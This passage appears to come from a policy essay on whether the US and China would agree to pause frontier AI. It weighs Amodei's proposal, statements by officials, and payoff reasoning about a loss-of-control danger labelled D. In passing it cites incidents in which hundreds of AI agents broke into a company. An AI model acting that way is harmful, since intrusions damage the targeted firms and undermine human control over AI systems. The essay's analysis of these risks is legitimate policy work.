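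Some of the people who build AI systems have asked for a slower pace, most clearly Amodei in his proposal to pace the frontier. His company sells frontier models, so he is arguing partly against its commercial interest, though a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect a company near the front. His position is good evidence that at least one leading developer takes the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence about governments, which would have to sign the agreement.

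The American government appears to believe that D is small. Hegseth's strategy, written before these incidents, treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely positive but that some aspects needed great care. Xi spoke there of guarding against safety risks and keeping AI "always" under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Lewis thinks China nevertheless expects to manage the risk without pausing development.

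The incidents can also support the opposite conclusion. Hundreds of agents breaking into a well-known company is alarming, but it also shows what such agents could do to an enemy. Bessent called Chinese models a threat and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government that thinks this way sees far more danger in its rival's programme than in its own.

The country leading the race may also accept a danger that it fully understands. If D is 2 and Washington expects the race to leave it 4 points better off than a draw, it gains nothing from a mutual halt. Daley makes the same point about his own proposal. A country that expects a decisive lead has no reason to give its rival warning, and a monitoring system cannot create a shared interest.

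A shared fear of losing control might not last, either. If researchers learn to make powerful AI reliable, D will fall and the technology will become more valuable to everyone who has it. Two governments that had agreed to stop because they could not trust their own systems would then gain much more by starting again.
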